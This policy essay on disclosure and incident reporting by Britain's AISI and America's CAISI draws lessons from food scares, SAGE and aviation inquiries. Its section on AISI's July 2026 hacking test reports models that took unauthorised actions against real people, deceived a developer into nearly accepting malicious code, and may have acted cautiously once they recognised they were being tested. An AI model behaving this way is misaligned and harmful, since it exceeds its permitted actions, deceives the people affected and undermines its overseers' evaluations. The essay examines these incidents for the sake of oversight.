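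The main weakness is how the directors expressed their uncertainty. They wrote that AI capabilities "could" advance faster than the ability to oversee them, which a reader could take to mean a 5% or a 60% chance. The American intelligence analyst Sherman Kent discovered this problem in 1951, after his office warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on those words what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

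British intelligence analysts now use a standard scale on which "likely", for example, means a probability of 55% to 75%. AISI could have used it too. Burnham would have learned more from a wide range, such as 10% to 50% within three years, than from "highly uncertain", and the research by van der Bles and Kerr suggests that the range would have done less damage to trust in AISI. A number can make a guess look like a measurement, but the directors had to have some rough probability in mind to decide that the matter was worth a letter to the prime minister.

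The letter also contained a claim that would be difficult to disprove. Self (2026), in *Burnham*, quotes the directors' warning that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way". This is quite possibly true, as it was of BSE, which had been in the food supply for years before the first human case. But if a lack of clear evidence does not count against the forecast, readers need to know what would. AISI could name a few measurements in advance, such as the share of research that AI leads at several companies, and say what levels would make it more or less worried.

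Burnham asked for the letter to be published, and no rule would have required it otherwise. Britain had a better arrangement for part of the COVID-19 pandemic. At first the government kept the minutes of its Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) and the names of most of its members secret, but it started publishing them in May 2020 after heavy criticism. On 21 September SAGE advised ministers to consider a short national lockdown. Ministers chose milder measures, and the public learned of the advice when the minutes came out three weeks later. England went into lockdown in November. Ministers were entitled to weigh the economic damage differently from the scientists, but the minutes let people see that they had made a choice and were not simply following the science.

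A similar rule for AISI could require ministers to publish its formal advice within, say, two months, with dangerous details removed. It should not cover every email or conversation, because officials need to be able to discuss tentative ideas in private. Even formal advice would change a little, since advisers who expect it to be published may write more cautiously or more dramatically. The Prime Minister's Office listed four "guardrails" that Burnham wants other countries to accept. One is that developers should be frank about the risks, so that governments and the public know about them. He has not yet promised similar openness about what his own institute tells him.

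### What CAISI stopped publishing

CAISI's record is harder to judge because it has not stopped publishing entirely. It has become more open about how to test a model than about what its own tests find. Its joint assessment of Kimi K3 appeared in July, after officials had reportedly told it to pause its public reports. In November it asked for comments on draft guidance, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is the improvement in what people can do with a model's help, like the rise from 10% to 18% in the earlier example.

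Members of both parties have complained. Ted Budd, the Republican senator who asked for CAISI's research to be published where possible, pointed to its earlier work on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), he argued that such reports let American businesses avoid unsafe products. He also noted that Trump's June order lets the director of the NSA decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers.

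In August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, made a more specific complaint in a letter to Howard Lutnick. He cited reports that CAISI's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer included results on censorship and propaganda (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). In its own AI plan, the administration had told CAISI to study both and publish its findings "as appropriate". Khanna asked for an explanation by 1 September.

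Gizmodo reports that the pause was prompted by concern that people could misuse advanced models for cyber-attacks or biological weapons. That is a serious reason to withhold some results, but it does not explain this case well. CAISI published a finding about Kimi K3's willingness to attempt hacking, which might interest a criminal, whereas results on whether a Chinese model repeats official propaganda would not help anyone build a weapon. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in May the Commerce Department removed from its website a description of CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and security does not explain that removal either.

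CAISI may not have run the propaganda tests, because it has a small budget and lost two directors in four months. But nobody outside CAISI can tell whether it skipped the tests or withheld the results.

### Keeping secrets without hiding results

Some results should stay secret. If AISI found prompts that reliably got a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax, publishing them would endanger people, and no gain in public trust would justify that. Developers also have a fair claim to keep their training methods from competitors. Both reasons are easy to abuse, since an official trying to avoid embarrassment can nearly always find a security risk and a company can call almost anything a trade secret. The EU's rule for food studies is a good model for handling commercial claims, because the company must justify each request for secrecy and a public body decides. AISI would need an act of Parliament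 to impose such a rule on unwilling developers, but it could include one in its agreements with willing ones.

When a developer can fix a weakness, delaying publication is often enough. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in software, normally gives the maker 90 days before it publishes the details. The delay protects users while the maker works on a repair, and the deadline stops the maker from keeping the flaw secret forever. AISI could adopt a similar period, but it would have to make exceptions for methods that work on many models at once, and for models that people have already downloaded, because no developer can repair those copies. A recipe for a pathogen should never be published.

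Where AISI cannot publish the details, it can often publish a summary, as Britain has done with Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. In 2010 Huawei opened a centre in Banbury where security-cleared staff examined its products for the British government. An oversight board under the head of the National Cyber Security Centre published a report every year. In 2018 the board said that it could give only limited assurance that the risks to national security were under control, and the next year it described serious defects in how Huawei wrote software. It named the company and explained the kinds of problem without revealing particular flaws that hackers could exploit. Huawei paid for the centre, which was a clear conflict of interest, so auditors checked the centre's independence each year.

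AISI could likewise say that it had found serious weaknesses in a named model, how many the developer had fixed, and how confident it was in the rest. It could then let a few outside scientists with security clearance read the full results and check that the summary was fair. They would need the right to publish, without AISI's permission, a short statement of whether they agreed. Otherwise readers would have no more reason to trust them than AISI. Few people have both the clearance and the expertise, and many of them have worked for the government or the companies. The public would still be relying on others' word, but not on AISI's alone, and the reviewers would not owe their jobs to the minister responsible for AISI.

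The cheapest remedy is for AISI and CAISI to keep a public list of their tests on each model, with each test's general subject, date, number of runs and whether they published the result. If they withheld a result, they would explain why, for example because of security or a developer's confidentiality. They should list each test before running it, as EFSA requires for studies, because a list compiled afterwards could omit embarrassing tests.

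Medicine offers some evidence that this works. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015), Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large American trials of heart disease treatments. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials reported a significant benefit. After researchers had to register their trials and declare in advance what they would measure, only two of 25 did. Other things changed over those years, and perhaps the easy discoveries had already been made, but some of the earlier successes probably came from researchers choosing which results to emphasise.

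A public list of tests should name only broad subjects such as "cyber" or "biology", because a detailed list might help an attacker by showing, for example, that nobody had tested a model's ability to attack water systems. Developers might dislike the list showing that a test's result was kept secret, because readers would suspect it was bad. Developers would then have a reason to agree to publish good results, and readers would be right to pay attention to which results stayed secret.

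## Responding to incidents and admitting error

A public list of tests would eventually include one that went badly wrong. On 28 July 2026 AISI discovered that models it was testing had acted against real people and organisations outside the test. It announced this itself a week later, though no law specified what it had to say or when.

### Whose failure it was

An institute's duty to the public depends on who failed. If a company's AI system causes harm, the company has most of the facts and should explain them. The institute should say whether it had tested the system, which version it saw, what it told the developer and what users should do now.

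After missing a warning, an institute should give a dated account of who had evidence of the danger and what they did with it. If the institute tested for the danger and found nothing, it should publish enough about the test for other experts to judge whether competent testers would have found the danger.

An institute owes the public the most when the mistake is its own, because it has the facts and a reason to hide them. It should tell the people affected before anyone else, stop whatever caused the harm, admit what it did wrong and let an outsider check its account. One event can involve all of these failures. The FSA's two best-known food scares show how hard it is to respond well even when somebody else is mainly to blame.

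### The Sudan I recall

Sudan I is a red industrial dye that causes cancer in animals, and some traders had used it to brighten chilli powder. The FSA had been getting contaminated products withdrawn since July 2003, according to Hansard (2005). One batch of Indian chilli had reached Britain in 2002, before the stricter controls, and Premier Foods put it in Worcester sauce. Other companies used the sauce in hundreds of products, such as ready meals.

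Premier told the Food Standards Agency (FSA) about the dye on 7 February 2005, and the FSA warned the public on 18 February. By 24 February it had named 474 affected products and set companies a deadline for withdrawing them, according to its *FSA News Item, 24 February 2005* (2005). It was the biggest recall of packaged food Britain had seen.

The FSA warned that the dye could contribute to an increased risk of cancer, but said that "at the levels present the risk is likely to be very small" and that it was sensible not to eat any more. It also told people there was no risk of immediate illness, according to slides published by EFSA. In a few lines, the warning clearly explained what the danger was, roughly how large it was and what to do about it, which British ministers had not managed with BSE.

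Critics accused the FSA both of acting too slowly and of overreacting. The Independent drew attention to the 11-day wait, but it also printed the view that the scare was largely unsubstantiated, since there was no evidence that the dye caused cancer in people. Both criticisms have some merit. The wait probably did almost no harm to health, and the FSA needed time to trace the sauce through long supply chains where some businesses kept few records. But it could have named the sauce as soon as it was sure of the contamination and added the other products later. By waiting for a long list, it left people to wonder whether it had been protecting the companies.

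Afterwards the FSA set up a task force of companies, consumer groups and local enforcement officers, which wrote guidance on preventing and handling such incidents. An independent panel also examined the FSA's response, but it did not report until 2007, by which time most shoppers had lost interest.

### The horse meat scandal

The FSA could not have delayed the news in January 2013, because its counterpart, the Food Safety Authority of Ireland, announced it. The Irish authority had tested 27 beef burger products and found horse DNA in ten. Most of the ten contained only traces, but horse made up about 29% of the meat in one burger sold by a major British retailer. The Irish authority told the FSA on 14 January and the public the next afternoon.

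According to *Review of Food Standards Agency response to the incident of contamination* (Troop, 2013), the FSA's incident team met on 15 January and decided that the agency would lead the British response. The FSA published a four-point plan the next day. But some staff did not see how serious the matter was, because nobody seemed likely to fall ill. Others wanted to wait, since only one product contained a lot of horse meat. The FSA announced that it would require testing across the industry only after another large company found high levels of horse meat in one of its products on 7 February. Pat Troop, a professor of public health, concluded that an organisation should prepare for the worse possibility at the start, because it is much easier to scale up early and scale down later than to catch up.

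Some professionals also told Troop that the FSA had been too quick to say the horse meat posed no safety concern. They had a point, because horses are often given phenylbutazone, a painkiller not allowed in human food, and the National Audit Office (2014) noted that the drug could have made the fraud a safety issue as well. The risk turned out to be very low, but an agency founded because of BSE should have been especially careful about offering reassurance before it had test results.

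Reviews differ on whether the scandal was also a missed warning. The National Audit Office's *Food safety and authenticity in the processed meat supply chain* found that the government had failed to identify the possibility of horse meat in beef products "despite indications of heightened risk". Reports of food fraud had risen by two-thirds in three years, to 1,380 in 2012, and Irish officials had told the FSA in November that they were developing a test for horse DNA. Troop interviewed about 50 people, found nobody who had foreseen the scandal, and thought that even a better intelligence programme might have missed it. The two findings are compatible, because there were reasons to look harder at cheap meat but none pointed clearly to horse.

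Troop's review is a good model for an institute. The FSA's board commissioned it on 17 April, while the scandal was still fresh. Troop had access to all the papers and any member of staff, and presented the main findings on 4 June at a board meeting open to the public, according to the Food Standards Agency's *FSA News Item, 4 June 2013* (2013). Troop finished the full report on 28 June, ten weeks after the board asked for it. Troop recommended that the FSA gather better intelligence, write a proper plan for major incidents, agree with Defra on who was responsible for what, and review its own powers. The review of powers mattered because the FSA could not make companies test their meat for horse or report the results, and had depended on their cooperation.

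The government also commissioned a wider review from Chris Elliott, a professor of food safety in Belfast. His review led to a new food crime unit within the FSA, and he told the Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee that he hoped a repeat was now substantially less likely. Troop advised him, so his review was not a completely fresh look at the same subject. But it could examine ministers' departments, which a review commissioned by the FSA could not easily do.

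### Stealing thunder

The FSA could attribute both scares to someone else's wrongdoing. An institute that has made its own mistake must decide whether to announce it before anyone else does. Trial lawyers call announcing bad news first "stealing thunder", and psychologists first tested the tactic in mock trials.

In *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials* (1993), Kipling Williams, Martin Bourgeois and Robert Croyle gave 257 students one of three versions of a criminal trial. In one version, the prosecutor revealed a damaging fact about the defendant. In another, the defence lawyer revealed it first and the prosecutor repeated it, and the third version left it out. The fact harmed the defendant significantly less when the defence raised it first. A second experiment, using a civil trial and 148 students, had a similar result. The researchers' analysis suggested that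 the early admission worked by making the side that offered it more credible.

Laura Arpan and David Roskos-Ewoldsen applied the idea to companies in 2005. Participants rated a company as more credible if it had disclosed a crisis itself than if someone else had revealed it, and those who found it more credible also thought the crisis less severe. Most later experiments have also found that self-disclosure helps, but their results differ on which organisations benefit more. Beldad, Laar and Hegner found that it preserved more trust for organisations with good reputations, while Bob Fennis and Wolfgang Stroebe found in *Softening the Blow* (2014) that it helped companies with poor reputations more. These studies don't show how much an admission would help an institute that few people have heard of.

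The benefit may also disappear if people see the admission as a tactic. In a later mock-trial study by Lara Dolnik, Trevor Case and Williams, stealing thunder stopped working when the opposing lawyer pointed it out to the jurors. AISI should therefore avoid congratulating itself on its openness.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from invented companies or defendants, and participants usually gave their opinions within minutes. In one real case, the University of Michigan's hospitals began in 2001 to tell patients about medical errors and offer compensation when the hospital was at fault. Allen Kachalia and colleagues reported in 2010 that new claims for compensation then fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient visits. This at least suggests that candour did not cause a large rise in lawsuits. But the study compared only the periods before and after the change, and claims may have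 been falling elsewhere too. In another case, the Dutch financial regulator announced its own error in 2016 and lost some of its reputation for competence, but its reputation for honesty did not measurably fall.

A more basic limit is that most of these experiments compare admitting a mistake with being exposed by someone else. A body that expects nobody to find out faces a different choice. If it cares only about its reputation, it gains from an admission when:

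loss of trust from admitting < chance of exposure × loss of trust from exposure

Suppose that admitting a mistake would lower public trust in an institute by 10 points, and having it exposed would lower trust by 25. Admitting it is then better for the institute's reputation only if the chance of exposure is above 40%. This calculation leaves out the best reasons to disclose, which are honesty and the people who were harmed. But it shows why the public should not rely on an institute's self-interest, which gives it the most reason to hide the errors that outsiders are least likely to discover. The institute therefore needs a disclosure rule that covers those errors too.

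### AISI's test in July 2026

AISI set seven models a hacking challenge and ran it 122 times. In 10 of those runs, models took unauthorised actions on the internet against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). In the most serious case, a model tried to deceive a software developer into accepting malicious code. The developer refused it, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

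AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July and stopped all the runs within about an hour of the alert. AISI published its account a week later, on 4 August, which was fast by the standards of the FSA in 2005.

The timing also made it easier for AISI to be candid. The Record called its announcement the third major disclosure in three weeks that AI agents had affected real systems during tests, after those by OpenAI and Anthropic. The software developer had seen the malicious code, an outsider had identified it, and AISI had to tell the website that hosted the project. The story had a well above 40% chance of coming out anyway. AISI deserves credit for telling it first, but the episode does not show what AISI would do about a mistake that only its own staff could see.

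AISI admitted in the report that it had deliberately given the models open access to the internet and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, to measure the most the models could do. It also admitted that nobody was watching the runs live, and that some of the instructions were wrong, so a model following them would conclude that there was no permitted way to finish the task. Mythos 5 tried a forbidden route in 7 of 10 runs with these faulty instructions, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). AISI added that the instructions did not fully explain the behaviour, because it also occurred in runs where the task could be solved by permitted means.

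AISI had once judged open internet access to be an acceptable risk. Its most important admission was that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. MAFF made the same kind of mistake about BSE. AISI also had two recent warnings that it did not mention alongside this admission: its own findings on cheating in hacking tests and OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face breach, both published on 21 July. The unauthorised actions in AISI's own test began four days later, on 25 July. That was not long for a government body to change its procedures, but AISI could probably have assigned someone to watch the test.

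The report presented some facts more favourably than they deserved. Its opening said the behaviour was contained within an hour of discovery, but only much further down did it say that the behaviour had started three days earlier. AISI also wrote that the "overwhelming majority" of runs had gone as intended, which was true of all seven models together. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the more useful figure that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%.

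AISI also described the episode as "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover", found in a "controlled evaluation". The first description is fair, but an evaluation that reaches strangers on the internet is not well controlled. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell said, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," and added that talk of AI "going rogue" could obscure the human decisions that made the incident possible. AISI described those decisions fairly in the body of its report, but it put the models' behaviour in the title.

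### What AISI did next

AISI told the affected website about the incident before publishing, worked with it to remove what the models had left behind, and helped it notify the users involved. AISI also contacted other affected parties. It was right to tell those affected before publishing, because people should not learn from a newspaper that a government test has targeted them.

AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests for about two months. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reported on 1 October that the institute had tightened limits on internet access, introduced live monitoring and reviewed how it designs tests, as it had promised. It could then resume most of its work. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped with the changes. Its technology chief had said in August that detection after the event "will not be enough" (Muncaster,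 2026, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*). AISI gave up about two months of these tests in a field that changes every few weeks, which is better evidence of its seriousness than an apology would have been.

AISI's mistake also gave it an idea for a new test. On 28 September it published results from simulations of similar attacks, according to its list of publications, and found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted them more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. The simulations didn't involve anyone on the internet.

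In October AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. Newer models did much better in both analyses. Anthropic suggested that better training might be part of the reason, while AISI could not rule out that the newer models had recognised the test and behaved cautiously, as XenoSpectrum reported. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the training explanation. If only one had investigated, readers might not have heard about the disagreement.

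AISI has not visibly kept its most important promise. In August it said it intended to work with METR, the non-profit evaluator, on an independent review, and that they were still settling the scope. In mid-November, more than three months after AISI's own disclosure, its list of publications included no such review, and the public did not know whether it had begun. METR does not appear to have published any findings. There may be a good explanation, since METR is small and was also examining the developers that autumn. But according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR published its investigation of OpenAI on 26 August, about five weeks after OpenAI's disclosure.

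### Who should investigate

An organisation can investigate its own mistake quickly because it has the records and knows how its systems work, but even an honest one may overlook things that preparing for an outside review can expose. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 test records and found three cases in which its models had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a group of records, which staff noticed in August while preparing files for METR's outside review. Those records contained a fourth case. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

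The government department responsible for an institute can order the institute's staff to hand over documents and can discipline them. But the department also funds the institute and praises it in speeches, and its own supervision may have been part of the problem. In AISI's case, even which department was responsible was unclear. The government had just moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, but *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) still placed it in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Officials who had been responsible for AISI for only a few weeks would have had little to hide, but they would also have known little about it.

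METR is more independent, but it can see only what the organisation under review agrees to show it, and that organisation may also limit what METR publishes. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, although METR could state its main conclusions freely and say where the gaps were. A review of AISI would raise similar problems, since AISI holds both state secrets and developers' secrets. METR also works in the same small field as AISI and may want its cooperation later. METR has at least been willing to report its own failings. In August METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from that spring, although it believed the attackers had obtained no sensitive information.

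Aviation has a stronger arrangement. Under the international rules, known as Annex 13, accident investigations are meant to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame. Investigators should send out a preliminary report within 30 days and publish a final one within a year if they can, or otherwise make a public statement on each anniversary of the accident. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch belongs to the transport department, but the law protects its independence and lets its inspectors enter premises, seize evidence and question witnesses. The US National Transportation Safety Board began in 1967 with administrative ties to the transport department, but Congress made it fully independent in 1975 because it might have to criticise that department. The board can therefore examine the aviation regulator as well as the airline.

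In 2022 American officials tried something similar for computer security by creating the Cyber Safety Review Board, made up of officials and industry experts. Two years later the board published a blunt report on how hackers linked to China had got into senior officials' email through Microsoft's systems. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable. But it had no power to demand evidence, and it existed only because the executive branch wanted it to. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed its members while they were investigating another Chinese hacking campaign.

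According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has asked AI companies to keep systematic records of incidents and to let independent researchers investigate the worst of them, or at least review the company's own investigation. METR's president, Chris Painter, stressed to American senators that policymakers needed reliable facts about what AI systems had done (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026).

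Britain could give that job to a small statutory unit with the powers of the air accident investigators. It would need to cover AISI as well as companies, and its head should not report to AISI's minister. Serious AI incidents might be too rare to keep a permanent staff busy, though three in three weeks suggests otherwise. The unit would also have to recruit from AISI, METR and the developers, so some investigators would be judging former colleagues. Aviation has the same problem, since many of its investigators used to be pilots and engineers, and it keeps them off cases involving recent employers. For a mistake like AISI's, which did no known harm, a prompt review by METR would have been enough. A statutory unit would matter more after an incident in which people died and nobody wanted to hand over the records.

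### Reporting duties in California and the EU

California's Senate Bill 53 has required developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office since January 2026. Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law covers catastrophic harm, model theft or loss of control that leads to injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape its controls. A company that fails to report can be fined up to $1 million.

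The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which most leading developers have signed, sets deadlines for the first report: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Developers should then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The legal duty has applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that ignore it.

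Neither law would have required AISI to report its July test to anyone, because both apply to developers and AISI is a British government body. The developers probably had no duty to report it either, because the attempts failed and nobody was hurt. Under both laws, reports go to officials, not to the public. California exempts them from its public records law, and from 2027 its emergency services office will publish only an anonymised yearly summary. This secrecy makes companies more willing to report, which helps officials notice patterns across several developers, but it does little to help a person whose computer a model has attacked.

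AISI has one firm deadline, set by British data protection law. Any organisation that loses control of personal data generally has 72 hours to tell the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people concerned. Parliament thought a fixed deadline was reasonable for a leaked mailing list, so a fixed deadline for reporting a test that targets members of the public would not be excessive.

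### What to publish, and when

AISI could adopt its own deadlines without waiting for Parliament. They should apply whenever one of its tests affects people outside the institute or it discovers a serious error in a published result. The first statement can be very short. For the July incident it might have been:

> "Yesterday, AI models that we were testing took actions on the public internet that we had not authorised. Some were aimed at real people. We have stopped the tests and are contacting those affected. We do not yet know whether anyone was harmed. We will publish what we know by 4 August."

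That would have given journalists a story with few facts for a week, and AISI would have had to answer many questions with "we don't know yet". But it would have committed AISI to a date before it knew how embarrassing the facts would be. The table gives the rest of the schedule, with the dates that would have applied in July.

| Deadline | What to publish | In AISI's case |
|---|---|---|
| One day | What happened in general terms, what has stopped, what affected people should do, and the date of the next statement | 29 July: the statement above |
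| One week | When it started and how long it went unnoticed, results for each model, known harm, known faults, and what remains uncertain | 4 August: AISI's actual report, with the three-day gap and Mythos 5's rate of 9 in 43 near the top |
| One month | The outside reviewer's name, terms and deadline, progress on repairs, and whether older tests had the same fault | 28 August: METR's terms, and first results from the check of past tests that AISI had promised |
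| After the inquiry | The full report without dangerous details, a note of what was removed and why, and a dated reply to each recommendation | Within 30 days of receiving METR's report |

AISI should be allowed to miss the one-day deadline if a statement would help an attacker or reach the victims before AISI did. In July it needed time to get the malicious material removed. But someone outside AISI, such as a senior official at the NCSC, should have to approve the delay, and AISI should later publish the reason for the delay and its length.

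After an incident involving a company's system, the institute could follow the same timetable, though it would have less to report. On the first day it would say whether it had tested the system, and within a week it would say what it had found and when it had told the developer. After a missed warning, the one-month report would matter most, because it takes time to establish who knew what, and an institute that rushed to clear itself might have to retract its statement.

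An institute should say plainly in each later statement what has changed since the earlier ones. If AISI had announced on 29 July that nobody was harmed and then found a victim, it would have needed to put the correction at the top of its next statement and send it to everyone who received the first. Because a review can run late or never start, AISI should report on the review's progress every month until it ends, as aviation investigators do every year. Under that rule, AISI would have had to say by the end of September whether METR had begun work and, if not, why.
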